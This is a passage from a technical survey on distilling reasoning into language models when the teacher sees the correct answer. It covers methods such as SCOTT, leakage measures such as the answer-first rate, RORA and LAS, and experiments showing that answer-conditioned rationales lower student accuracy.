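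Wen and colleagues also used the rival methods to train the same seven-billion-parameter model. RAVR averaged 47.8% over nine tests, no better than the best answer-blind method at 47.9%, while their own mixture reached 50.2%. Lin and colleagues had reported a modest lead for RAVR on a smaller model trained on general questions, with 44.8% against 43.5% for the best answer-blind method. So how much the label helps seems to depend heavily on how a method uses it.

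Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning*, give the clearest account of what a student learns from such a teacher. Their models reason about images in vectors instead of words, which simplifies the mathematics. They split the teacher's average vector into a part that depends on the question and a shift $\delta(x, y)$ that depends on the label. The student isn't given the label, so the best match it can learn is the first part plus the average of the shift over the possible answers. It learns this average as a bias, without the label that made the shift useful, much like the habit of asserting in the invented example.

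Their remedy is a second KL term, which pulls the teacher towards the student while the first pulls the student towards the teacher. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the second term reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

### SCOTT and the case for more dependence

All these methods treat the teacher's distance from the answer-blind model as a drawback. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) set out to increase it because they were worried about rationales that have too little to do with the answer. In a sample of 100 rationales written by GPT-3, 42% gave no information beyond the question and 37% did not justify the answer. Their own teacher, a model with 20 billion parameters, wrote "The back is not a fruit" in response to a question about whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, even with the answer "no" in its prompt.

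SCOTT changes how the teacher chooses each token $t$. It computes

$$G(t) = \log \frac{P(t \mid x, y, r_{<t})}{P(t \mid x, y', r_{<t})}$$

where $r_{<t}$ is the rationale so far and $y'$ is either a wrong answer or nothing at all. $G$ is high for tokens that the label makes more probable, and SCOTT adds it to the token's ordinary score. If $y'$ is empty, the sum of $G$ over a rationale, averaged over what the teacher writes, is essentially the KL term. SCOTT therefore rewards roughly the quantity that the bound subtracts.

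The rationales improved by the researchers' standard. When decoding contrasted the correct answer with a wrong one, the teacher model wrote that the spine supports the body and that someone with back pain would not be able to pick strawberries. Human raters judged that 63% of such rationales supported the answer, compared with 48% under ordinary decoding, though the raters agreed with one another only moderately.

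SCOTT also trains its student on rationales for wrong answers. The teacher writes an argument for a wrong answer, and the student learns to give that answer when it sees the argument. This teaches the student to follow its rationale instead of jumping from the question to a familiar answer. A student trained on human-written rationales mostly took that shortcut. Scrambling half the words in its rationales lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA by as little as 1.1 points. SCOTT's students lost more accuracy when the researchers scrambled their rationales and gained more when the researchers gave them better ones. Without these changes, their accuracy was about the same as that of the other students.

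Wang and colleagues say their aim is faithfulness (the rationale really determines the answer) rather than higher accuracy. They compared SCOTT with human rationales and with other answer-conditioned ones, but not with a student trained on filtered answer-blind rationales, so we can't tell from their results whether conditioning the rationales on the label made the student worse.

Under TRICE and the variational methods, a rationale is good if the model could have written it without the label and it leads to the right answer. Under SCOTT, a rationale is good if it supports only that answer, so that changing the rationale changes the answer. "The back is not a fruit" could pass the first test, since a weak model might well write it without the label and then happen to say "no", but it fails the second. Subtracting 6 "because that leaves 47" passes the second test, since it supports only 47,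 but fails the first because it requires knowing 47 in advance. Listing the six multiples of 15 passes both tests.

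## How to tell whether the answer has shaped a rationale

A careful reader can often tell whether a short rationale counts the multiples of 15 or works back from the answer, 47. But a training set may contain 100,000 rationales, some as long as a magazine article, so researchers need measures that a program can compute. The simplest measures use only the text and the label. Others also require a language model's probabilities or a second set of rationales written without the label.

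### Finding where the answer appears

The simplest check needs only the rationale and a list of tell-tale phrases to search for, such as "the answer is provided" or "since we know the answer". It would have caught the remarks that the CrowdStrike team found in its model's output, but it misses any wording that isn't on the list, such as "because that leaves 47".

A search for the label itself depends less on wording. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one to study how one model's reasoning helps another. For competition problems with whole-number answers, a program searched the text for the gold number standing alone. This works well for an answer like 468, but a 6 can easily appear in a calculation for other reasons.

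Answers in words can be paraphrased, so for multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles the researchers used a language model as a judge. They split each rationale into ten segments and gave the judge the segments and the gold answer. The judge had to mark the first segment that contained the complete answer in one continuous statement, without solving the problem or joining fragments from separate steps. The researchers checked 50 of its decisions on each dataset by hand and agreed with all 100.

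The judge misses partial leakage because it looks for the complete answer. The solution to each logic puzzle has many parts, such as who lives in which house. The researchers cut rationales off at various points and had a second model answer from the visible text alone. In 40.1% of cases, the second model first solved the puzzle before the complete answer had appeared. On average, 82.8% of the parts had appeared by its first correct solution. A second judge prompt, which marks each part as it appears, detects this partial leakage.

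All the rationales in that study were answer-blind, so finding the answer in a text doesn't show that anyone supplied it.

### The answer-first rate

To compute the answer-first rate of a set of rationales $C$, Lee and colleagues record $\mathrm{pos}(c)$, the point at which rationale $c$ first mentions the gold answer, from 0 at the start of the reasoning to 1 at the end. Then

$$\mathrm{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{pos}(c) < 0.2]$$

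where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The cut-off of 20% is arbitrary, but it makes little difference. In the answer-conditioned set, 43.4% of rationales stated the answer in the first 10% of the reasoning, 46.8% in the first 20% and 49.6% in the first 30%. (The published rate of 47.4% leaves out eleven rationales that never state the answer.)

How often answer-blind rationales state the answer early depends heavily on the question. Lee and colleagues looked at the questions whose answer-conditioned rationales were answer-first. The answer-blind rationales for the same questions were answer-first 48.9% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the remaining questions. It is therefore more informative to compare the two rates on the same questions:

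$$\Delta\mathrm{AFR} = \mathrm{AFR}_{\text{answer-conditioned}} - \mathrm{AFR}_{\text{answer-blind}}$$

The difference was 20.8 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, the researchers' main model, and ranged from −0.2 to 26.6 points across eight models. They use this difference to predict how much the rationales will harm a student.

The answer-conditioned rationales were also shorter, with a median of 18,200 characters against 24,700, which could distort a measure based on relative position. But the difference also appeared in a fixed window, with 42.0% of the answer-conditioned rationales and 12.2% of the answer-blind ones stating the answer within the first 1,000 characters. Programming tasks have no single answer to search for, so the researchers looked early in the reasoning for fragments copied from the reference solution, and found them in 13.0% of answer-conditioned rationales and 1.3% of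 answer-blind ones.

This measure does not flag a rationale that states the answer only at the end, no matter how the teacher chose the steps. The edited divisibility rationale, which subtracts 6 "for the overlap" and ends at 47, would not count as answer-first. Students trained only on answer-conditioned rationales with a late answer still lost some accuracy, so an early answer can't be the only problem with such data.

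### Three anchoring measures

Peng and colleagues define three measures of how strongly a rationale $R$ is anchored to the answer $A$ that the teacher saw. They tested these measures on requests people had typed to chatbots, for which the "answer" is a full written response instead of a number or an option.

**Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the rationale. It ignores common words such as "the", and also words from the question $Q$, which a rationale would probably use anyway. For the remaining words $w$,

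$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_w \mathrm{idf}(w)\, \min(\mathrm{tf}_R(w), \mathrm{tf}_A(w))}{\sum_w \mathrm{idf}(w)\, \mathrm{tf}_A(w)}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}$ counts how often a word occurs in the rationale or the answer, and $\mathrm{idf}$ gives more weight to rare words. If the answer is "discount store" and the rationale mentions only "discount", the score is one half, assuming that both words are equally rare. The measure misses paraphrases. It is also almost useless when the answer is a single number, because any rationale that reaches 47 contains all of the answer "47" and scores 1.

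**Trajectory anchoring** measures how much the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about the next token. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$, is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The measure is the average drop in entropy when the answer joins the prompt:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t=1}^{|R|} \Big[ H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

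Here $|R|$ is the number of tokens in the rationale, and $R_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The calculation requires a model's probabilities, which should come from the teacher because another model's uncertainty may respond differently to the answer. Computing entropy at every token takes a lot of compute, so Peng and colleagues sample it at five points, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the way through the rationale.

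The edited divisibility rationale gives a small example. Suppose that one of the five points falls just before the "6" in "Taking off 6 for the overlap", and that without the label the model considers 3, 5, 6 and 15 equally likely. The entropy is then $4 \times \tfrac14 \times \log_2 4 = 2$ bits. With 47 in the prompt, suppose that the model gives 6 a probability of 7/8 and 5 a probability of 1/8. The entropy falls to

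$$\tfrac78 \log_2 \tfrac87 + \tfrac18 \log_2 8 \approx 0.17 + 0.38 = 0.54 \text{ bits (before rounding)}$$

The drop is 1.46 bits. If the label makes no difference at the other four points, the score is $1.46 / 5 \approx 0.29$ bits. The measure detects a dependence that a phrase search and the answer-first rate would both miss. But if the sampled point had fallen a few words later, the score might have been zero. Averages over thousands of rationales are therefore much more reliable than any single score.

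Entropy also doesn't depend on which token the model prefers. Suppose the model is 90% sure of 5 without the label and 90% sure of 6 with it, and the remaining probability is spread in the same way. The label has changed the step, but the two entropies are equal, so the gap is zero. A KL divergence between the two distributions would detect the change. Peng and colleagues report both measures for several additional methods. One had a trajectory score of 0.02, about the same as answer-blind rationales, but a KL divergence of 0.56, compared with 0.96 for ordinary answer-conditioned rationales.

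**Probabilistic anchoring** measures the influence in the other direction, from the rationale to the answer. Let $\ell(A \mid C)$ be the average $\log_2$ probability per token that the model gives to the answer in context $C$. Its negative is the answer's surprisal, and the measure is the share of that surprisal which the rationale removes:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)}$$

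A negative score counts as zero. Suppose the model gives "47" a probability of 1/16 after reading the question (a surprisal of 4 bits) and 1/2 after also reading the rationale (1 bit). The score is $(4 - 1)/4 = 0.75$. Comparing the answer's probability after successive portions of the rationale also shows which portions carry information about the answer, even if none states it outright.

Peng and colleagues built artificial texts to check that the measures can give different results for the same text. One was the answer itself with most of its content words replaced by placeholders. With Qwen3-8B as the scoring model, this text had a lower lexical score than answer-blind rationales but reached the top of the trajectory scale. Another was an answer-blind rationale with a jumble of terms from the answer added at the end. It reached the top of the probabilistic scale but also scored 70 out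 of 100 on trajectory anchoring, so those two measures overlap.

In the main experiment, trajectory anchoring averaged 0.32 for ordinary answer-conditioned rationales and 0.02 for answer-blind ones. The type of task may account for some of this difference. An answer-blind rationale for an open-ended request may lead to a response quite different from the reference response, in which case seeing the reference would do little to help predict the rationale's next token. The gap could be smaller for questions with one right answer.

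For the paper's main comparison, the researchers rescaled these raw values so that answer-blind rationales score 0 and the median of four prompting methods scores 50. On that scale, the 0.32 becomes 47.5, which is not a percentage.

### An entropy measure that followed length

An earlier version of the work used a different measure in place of trajectory anchoring. It divided each rationale into steps, calculated the average entropy of each step and combined two features of the resulting curve:

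$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{ent}} = \sqrt{G \cdot L}$$

$G$ is high when entropy varies little over the whole rationale, and $L$ is high when the jumps between neighbouring steps are uneven. The idea was that a model that already has the answer explores little and keeps returning abruptly to that answer.

This measure describes the shape of a finished text and never uses the answer, so a short, smooth rationale can get a low score even if it depends entirely on the label. Longer rationales tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between score and length after the researchers removed the average differences between prompting methods. The same correlation for trajectory anchoring was −0.07.

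Suppression prompts had also seemed to make a rationale more dependent on the answer, because they raised the measure's score from 55.9 to 57.4, or to 58.4 with a stronger prompt. When the researchers recalibrated the measure against answer-blind rationales, the ordinary suppression prompt scored slightly below the baseline (10.65 against 10.88) and the stronger one slightly above it (11.53). They retired the measure and now base their case against suppression on trajectory anchoring.

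### Leakage in human-written rationales

People who write rationales for a dataset usually know the answer and often give it away. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) studied CoS-E and ECQA, two collections of rationales that crowdworkers wrote for CommonsenseQA. Raters found that 43.3% of the CoS-E rationales and 83.3% of the ECQA ones leaked the correct answer. In another test, raters who saw the rationale and the options but not the question picked the right option 43% of the time for CoS-E and 78% for ECQA.

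ECQA leaked more than CoS-E but was also more informative. Raters found useful background knowledge in 85.8% of ECQA rationales, compared with 30.0% of CoS-E rationales. Leakage can make a rationale look helpful even when it adds no such knowledge. Sun and colleagues trained a small language model with rationales for 5% of its examples, then let it read CoS-E rationales while answering new questions. It got 89.0% right when the rationale leaked the answer but added no background, and 59.9% when the rationale added background but didn't leak the answer.

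### Measuring support without rewarding leakage

Researchers who evaluate explanations had therefore been looking for measures that a leaked answer can't inflate. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, use a second model, the simulator, to guess the output $\hat{y}$ of the model under study. For each example, the gain from the explanation $e$ is

$$\mathbf{1}[\hat{y} \mid x, e] - \mathbf{1}[\hat{y} \mid x]$$

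where each term is 1 if the simulator guesses correctly from the inputs shown and 0 otherwise. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can guess the output from the explanation alone. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is the average of two means: the mean gain over leaking explanations and the mean gain over non-leaking ones. This stops the larger group from dominating the result.

The simulator classifies about 85% of human explanations in CoS-E as leaking, and about 97% of those in e-SNLI, a language inference dataset. The CoS-E figure is about twice what Sun and colleagues' raters found, perhaps because a trained model can use cues that people overlook. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since an explanation can state the answer and still explain it. But LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty.

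Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare a rationale $r$ with a vacuous one, $b$, which only joins the question and the label into a sentence. An example is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is

$$\mathrm{REV} = \log g(y \mid r, b) - \log g'(y \mid b)$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are the probabilities that two trained evaluation models give to the label $y$. A positive score means that the rationale adds information in support of the label, zero means that it adds nothing, and a negative score means that it doesn't support the label. The score can be positive for a wrong label, so it measures support and not truth.

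Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to make the evaluation model ignore leaked wording, in three steps:

1. A small model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. It is too simple to follow the reasoning, so the words that influence it most are likely to be leaks.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, so that "The answer is True" may become "The answer is False".
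3. The evaluation model trains on all versions, always with the original label and with a penalty that discourages it from relying on anything that differs between them.

Simply masking the suspicious words doesn't work, because the gaps are informative. In English, for instance, a mask between an auxiliary and the main verb probably hides a "not". The final score is

$$\mathrm{RORA} = \log p_\Phi(y \mid x, r) - \log p_\Theta(y \mid x)$$

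where $p_\Phi$ comes from the evaluation model after this training and $p_\Theta$ from a model that sees only the question. Jiang and colleagues compared the measures on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. The scales differ, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Rationale | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
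| The same facts plus a sentence stating the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer joined into one sentence | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| A sentence stating the answer, alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA scores the facts above the bare answer and hardly changes its score when someone adds the answer to the facts. Its scores also correlated more strongly with human ratings of individual rationales, at 0.36 against 0.05 for REV.

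RORA still can't be used to tell whether the writer knew the answer, because a fact that supports the answer is just as informative to a reader either way. On StrategyQA, the highest-scoring rationales, at 0.283, came from GPT-4, which had the answer in its prompt.

### A sound derivation also makes its answer predictable

Probabilistic anchoring and RORA start from nearly the same quantity, the rise in the answer's log-probability when a model is given the rationale. Peng and colleagues treat a high value as a warning that the rationale depends on the answer, while Jiang and colleagues treat it as a sign of quality. Both readings make sense, because a good derivation should also make its answer predictable. A rationale that lists the six multiples of 15 and then subtracts 6 from 53 makes 47 nearly certain, but so does one that opens with "The answer is 47".

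Long answers reduce this problem because sound reasoning about how to reply to a chatbot request shouldn't determine the exact wording of a long reply. Answer-blind rationales removed only 0.3% of the reference response's surprisal on average. Ordinary labels, such as a number or an option, are much shorter, so a good derivation should score close to 1, and a lower score may only mean that the reasoning is vague.

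Model judges can look for signs of backward reasoning instead of predictability. Peng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rate 500 rationales from each of several methods. The judges first rated whether each rationale could stand by itself, without seeing the answer. They then saw the answer and rated how answer-driven the rationale looked. Both judges agreed on which method was best, but their average ratings of the same ordinary answer-conditioned rationales differed by 0.8 points on the first question and 0.9 on the second, so a single judge's score means little. Judges can also miss a rationale's dependence on the answer when the text doesn't show it.

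Comparing the rationales with answer-blind ones for the same questions is more informative, because it accounts for the predictability that any correct derivation would have. The change in the answer-first rate uses this comparison, but it describes a whole set and can't identify which rationales the label shaped. Planting a wrong label is still the most direct test for a single question. But this requires new output from the teacher, so it tests how the teacher handles the question, not the rationale already in the training set.

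## What answer-conditioned rationales do to the student

Training on answer-conditioned rationales can make a student worse, although such rationales can be correct in every step. Lee and colleagues trained two students on the same problems, one with answer-blind rationales and the other with rationales that the teacher wrote after being shown the label and asked to reach it. The second student became much worse at mathematics than the same model with no extra training.

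### Two training sets from the same problems

The teacher and both students were copies of Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The teacher attempted each problem twice with only the problem in its prompt and twice with the label added. The researchers applied the same correctness filter to both sets of rationales, kept the first correct one of each kind, and dropped any problem without both, which left 935 problems. The students then trained with identical settings, on problems that appeared in none of the tests.

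Each student trained on its rationales once, in batches of 48, so its weights were updated only about 20 times. The figures below are average accuracies over three runs with different random seeds. Minerva is a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, and AIME is a US mathematics competition for strong school students.

| Test | Answer-blind student | Answer-conditioned student | Leakage penalty (points) |
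|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

The model scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before training. Answer-blind training barely changed that score, so nearly all of the gap on that test comes from answer-conditioned training making the model worse. The penalty was similar across the three runs, at 15.6, 16.6 and 16.4 points. AIME has only 60 problems over the two years, but the penalty there was at least 26.7 points in every run.

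Harder problems mostly brought larger losses. On MATH-500, which grades its problems from 1 to 5, the loss was zero at level 1, 14 to 15 points at levels 2 and 3, 21.4 at level 4 and 18.9 at level 5. As a share of the answer-blind student's score, the loss was 5% on GSM8K, 17% on MATH-500, 21% on Minerva and 38% on AIME. Both students scored lower on Minerva than on MATH-500, but the loss in points was smaller because a student that gets only half the questions right has fewer points to lose.

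The answer-conditioned rationales were also shorter, and training on shorter reasoning might by itself have taught the student to reason less. To test this explanation, the researchers cut each answer-blind rationale to the length of its answer-conditioned partner, kept the correct answer and trained a third student on the result. That student scored 95.0% on MATH-500, so the cuts did almost no harm, even though some of the shortened rationales presumably broke off before the derivation was complete.

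### Wrong answers and unfinished attempts

The answer-conditioned student scored 16 points lower on MATH-500 than the answer-blind student, with roughly 7 points lost to unfinished attempts and 9 to wrong answers. It gave no usable answer within the 32,768-token limit on 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. On the problems that both students answered, it was 9.5 points less accurate. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, showed the same pattern more strongly, with 12.6% of attempts unfinished and a gap of 21.1 points on the rest.

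When the same outputs were scored under different length limits, the penalty was largest at about 8,000 tokens. It shrank at higher limits but was still about 16 points at the full limit.

The student ran out of space despite being trained on shorter rationales. Its own rationales on MATH-500 were 29% longer than those of the answer-blind student. Lee and colleagues suggest that it kept writing without settling on an answer because it had never learned to work out an unknown one. The training data may have made this worse. When a teacher that has seen the label states an answer early, the answer is right and the later working can agree with it. A student without the label will often guess wrong, and it has had few examples of what to do when its working contradicts its guess.

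### The harm in a single line

If early answers are the problem, rationales that state the answer early should harm the student more than those that state it late. The researchers grouped the 935 answer-conditioned rationales by whether the answer appeared before the 20% mark used for the answer-first rate, and trained a separate student on each group.

The two groups cover different problems, which could itself affect the result, so the researchers also trained students on the answer-blind rationales for each group's problems. They then took the rationales with early answers, deleted only the line where the answer first appeared in each, and trained another student on the rest. These are the MATH-500 scores from one run.

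| Answer-conditioned rationales | Student's score | Answer-blind student, same problems | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the first 20% (438 rationales) | 64.2% | 94.0% | 29.8 |
| Answer later or never (497 rationales) | 86.2% | 94.8% | 8.6 |
| Answer in the first 20%, first answer line deleted | 88.8% | 94.0% | 5.2 |

The two answer-blind students scored almost the same, so the choice of problems explains very little. The relevant difference, between the two penalties, is 21.2 points (29.8 − 8.6) in this run and averages 16.9 over three runs. Length can't explain this difference either, because the rationales with early answers were longer.

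The deleted line had a median length of 302 characters, about 1.4% of the rationale. Removing it raised the score by 24.6 points from 64.2%, the lowest of three runs, or by 21.5 points from their average of 67.3%. It is surprising that so little text does so much harm, because every token counts equally in the training objective. The likely reason is that the line turns the working after it into a check on the stated answer. A student that learns to write "The answer is 47" first has to produce its answer before it has done any work.

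This helps separate the two faults of answer-conditioned rationales. The deletion removed explicit leakage, or at least its first instance, but it could not remove answer dependence, because the label had already influenced the other steps. A penalty of only about 5 points remained, so explicit leakage seems to have caused most of the harm on MATH-500. Answer dependence could still matter more on problems that are harder for the model.

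The student also picked up the habit. On MATH-500, where it saw no labels, the answer-conditioned student stated its final answer in the first 20% of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student and 38.7% for the untrained model. Easy problems may also lead to early answers, but the gap between the two trained students was still 9.4 points on the 387 problems that all three models solved. Part of this gap comes from the longer rationales, in which the first 20% covers more text. When the researchers used a fixed number of characters instead, the gap on problems of matched difficulty fell to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

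Of the answer-conditioned student's 62 rationales that ended in a wrong answer, 74.2% were answer-first, compared with 44.7% of its rationales that ended in a right answer.

### Predicting the loss before training

Measuring how much the answer-first rate changes between a teacher's answer-blind and answer-conditioned rationales requires no training. Lee and colleagues asked whether this change predicts the penalty. They repeated the experiment on eight models from four families, with each model learning from its own rationales. In the table, "DeepSeek" refers to Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. All accuracies are for MATH-500.

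| Model | Change in answer-first rate (points) | Untrained | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | −0.2 | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | 9.3 | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 11.0 | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 |
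| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 |

The correlation between the change and the penalty is 0.96, and each extra point of change goes with about one extra point of lost accuracy. Models that start out more accurate also tend to lose more, but the correlation is still 0.91 after controlling for initial accuracy.

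For four of the models, the researchers recorded a prediction of the penalty before they evaluated the trained students. They predicted 17.4 points for Llama-Nemotron-8B and observed 17.6. Two other predictions were 7.5 (observed 8.8) and 10.1 (observed 12.2). The largest miss was for Qwen3-1.7B, with 24.4 predicted and 29.8 observed. All four predictions were too low, but within the stated margin of about nine points. When the researchers retrained Qwen3-1.7B on about four times as many problems, its penalty was 24.8.

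This is an impressive record for a measurement that takes so little effort, but it rests on eight data points, six of them from single training runs. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. The low end of the line also depends partly on the DeepSeek Llama model, which is a poor test case because answer-blind training alone lowered its score by 12 points, but leaving it out barely changes the correlation.

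The fit excludes a ninth model, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Its answer-first rate rose by 45.5 points when it was given the label, the largest change of any model, and the fit predicted a penalty of 47.4. But both of its students produced repetitive loops and scored under 5%, so their results can't test the prediction. The fit is therefore untested for changes above 27 points. It is also untested for models larger than 14 billion parameters and for other training methods, since every student was trained with the same recipe.

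### Other teachers, code and multiple choice

When a model trains on its own rationales, a large penalty from answer-conditioned ones could reflect a fragile student rather than bad data. Qwen3-8B was therefore trained on rationales from two unrelated teachers. The penalty was 14.8 points with Llama-Nemotron-8B as the teacher and 10.2 with GLM-Z1-9B. These teachers' answer-blind rationales were also unfamiliar to Qwen3-8B, but students trained on them scored 94.0% and 93.0%, close to the untrained model. Unfamiliar text therefore explains only a small part of the loss.

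Results for a smaller student varied much more. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on Qwen3-8B's rationales, had penalties of 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points in three runs. The average of 6.9 points has the same sign as the other results, but three runs that vary this much aren't enough to establish a penalty.

In programming, the "label" was a reference solution, and a rationale passed the filter if its final code passed the tests. After training on 379 problems, the penalty was 9.5 points on MBPP+ and 9.2 points on HumanEval+, two sets of programming tasks. The MBPP+ penalty appeared in every run, and shortening the answer-blind rationales again made almost no difference. The HumanEval+ penalty is statistically weak, at 1.6 standard errors.

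The penalty disappeared on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer-conditioned student scored 40.2% and the answer-blind one 37.6%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 54.0% and 54.8%. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm is confined to tasks in which the model must derive its answer. That fits their other results, but these students had trained on mathematics problems and were only tested on multiple-choice questions, so the comparison did not test whether answer-conditioned rationales for multiple-choice questions would harm a student.

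### Hints only for the failures

The main experiment used problems that the teacher could solve unaided, so the teacher would not have needed the label. Lee and colleagues also imitated STaR. They started with correct rationales that the teacher generated without the label, and for the problems it got wrong, they added rationales generated with the label as a hint.

With Qwen3-8B, hinted rationales made up 45.8% of the combined set, and adding them lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 95.2% to 91.2%. With the DeepSeek Qwen 7B model, they made up 27.6%, and accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.7%. If harm were proportional to the share of hinted rationales, the losses would have been about 7.4 and 2.0 points instead of 4.0 and 1.5. The researchers suggest that what the students learned from the extra problems offset part of the damage.

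Qwen3-8B had little to gain from those problems, because it already solved 95% of the test. Its accuracy also fell, to 90.8%, when it trained on the ordinary rationales from the problems' source dataset. A strong model is easy to damage in this way, so the STaR comparison was unlikely to show a benefit from hinted rationales. The 7B model had more room to improve, and training with or without hints raised it well above its original 79.6%, but it still did slightly better without them.

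### Similar losses in other experiments

The closest independent replication is by Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*. They used the DeepSeek Qwen 7B model as its own teacher and made two training sets of 800 correct rationales. They gave the model only the problem for one set, and added a complete correct solution, including the exploratory thinking behind it, for the other.

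| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
| Rationales written from the problem alone | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Rationales written with a solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

The MATH-500 gap of 25.4 points is more than three times what Lee and colleagues measured for the same model. The rationales written with a solution in view averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for those written without one, and the comparison did not control for length. Some of the loss may therefore come from the student imitating very short reasoning.

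Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to lost expressions of doubt. They counted ten words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" in the model's responses to 100 problems. A typical unaided response contained 182.5 of them, and one written with the full solution in view contained 8.8. The rate per thousand tokens fell from about 14 to 5. The amount of information in the hint matters a good deal. When the model saw only the solution's final write-up, without the thinking, a typical response still contained 159.8 of these words and was nearly as long as an unaided one.

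To test whether the words themselves matter, the researchers penalised them during ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell, but less than when the model learned from a teacher that could see solutions. This supports their account and is compatible with the evidence about early answers, since a model that already has the answer has little reason to doubt itself. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) also reports less checking, backtracking and hedging in models trained by a teacher with privileged information, even after adjusting for length.

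That second study concerns on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher writes no rationale, so the student has no early answer to copy. Even so, giving the teacher extra information often helps the student little. In *One Student, Many Teachers*, a teacher that saw the label raised the student's mathematics score by 0.3 points, while a teacher with a tuned prompt and no label raised it by 8.1.

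Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, examined why. They used Qwen3 models of three sizes as teachers and students, and gave the teachers a worked solution as privileged information. The solution made the teachers far better at solving problems. On problems that the 4B model had failed 12 times in a row, its accuracy rose from 1.1% to 64.2%. But even with the solution, the teachers flagged as wrong only 13% to 25.5% of partial attempts that contained a mistake.

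Showing the teacher the solution didn't help the students either. When students answered without a separate thinking stage, those whose teacher saw only the problem beat those whose teacher also saw the solution by 15.2 points at 4B and 8.6 at 8B. At 1.7B the difference was too small to be sure of, and with a thinking stage the differences were small and mixed. The large gains came from letting the teacher think when the student didn't, and Qiu and Agarwal point out that without a problem-only teacher for comparison, researchers could easily have credited those gains to the solution.

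### Where showing the label helped

*HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest contrary result for written rationales. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher wrote rationales for 919 old AIME problems to train weaker models. The teacher first made 30 unaided attempts at each problem. If fewer than 15 succeeded, it made 30 more with the label in view. If at most one succeeded, the researchers also took ten of its failed attempts, cut each just before an early point where the teacher's uncertainty jumped, and had it continue from there with the label. They discarded the most suspicious fifth of all these rationales. The final training set had 5,777 answer-blind rationales and 3,652 answer-conditioned ones.

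A 14-billion-parameter student trained in stages on this mixture scored 54.0% on AIME 2024. A student trained only on answer-blind rationales scored 34.2%, even though its teacher had made as many attempts in total, including 260 at each of the hardest problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is about six problems. But the student trained on the mixture also had a higher average across five tests, 58.9% to 51.1%, and two other students also improved with the mixture.

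Part of this gain came from the filter and the training schedule. Without the filter, the 14B student's AIME 2024 score dropped to 42.1% and its average over the five tests was 54.2%. That average is still above the 51.7% of an answer-blind student with its own staged schedule, which suggests that the hinted rationales helped somewhat even before filtering.

Lee and colleagues compared two rationales for the same problem, which isolates the harm of showing the label. Zhang and colleagues used the label mostly for hard problems where the teacher had few or no correct rationales, so their result combines that harm with the benefit of the added rationales. The benefit was probably large, because their students were much weaker than the teacher and had a lot to learn from hard problems. Many of the hinted rationales also began with the teacher's own unaided reasoning, so the label could not have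 shaped their opening lines. Early answers, the most damaging feature in Lee and colleagues' experiment, should therefore have been rarer.

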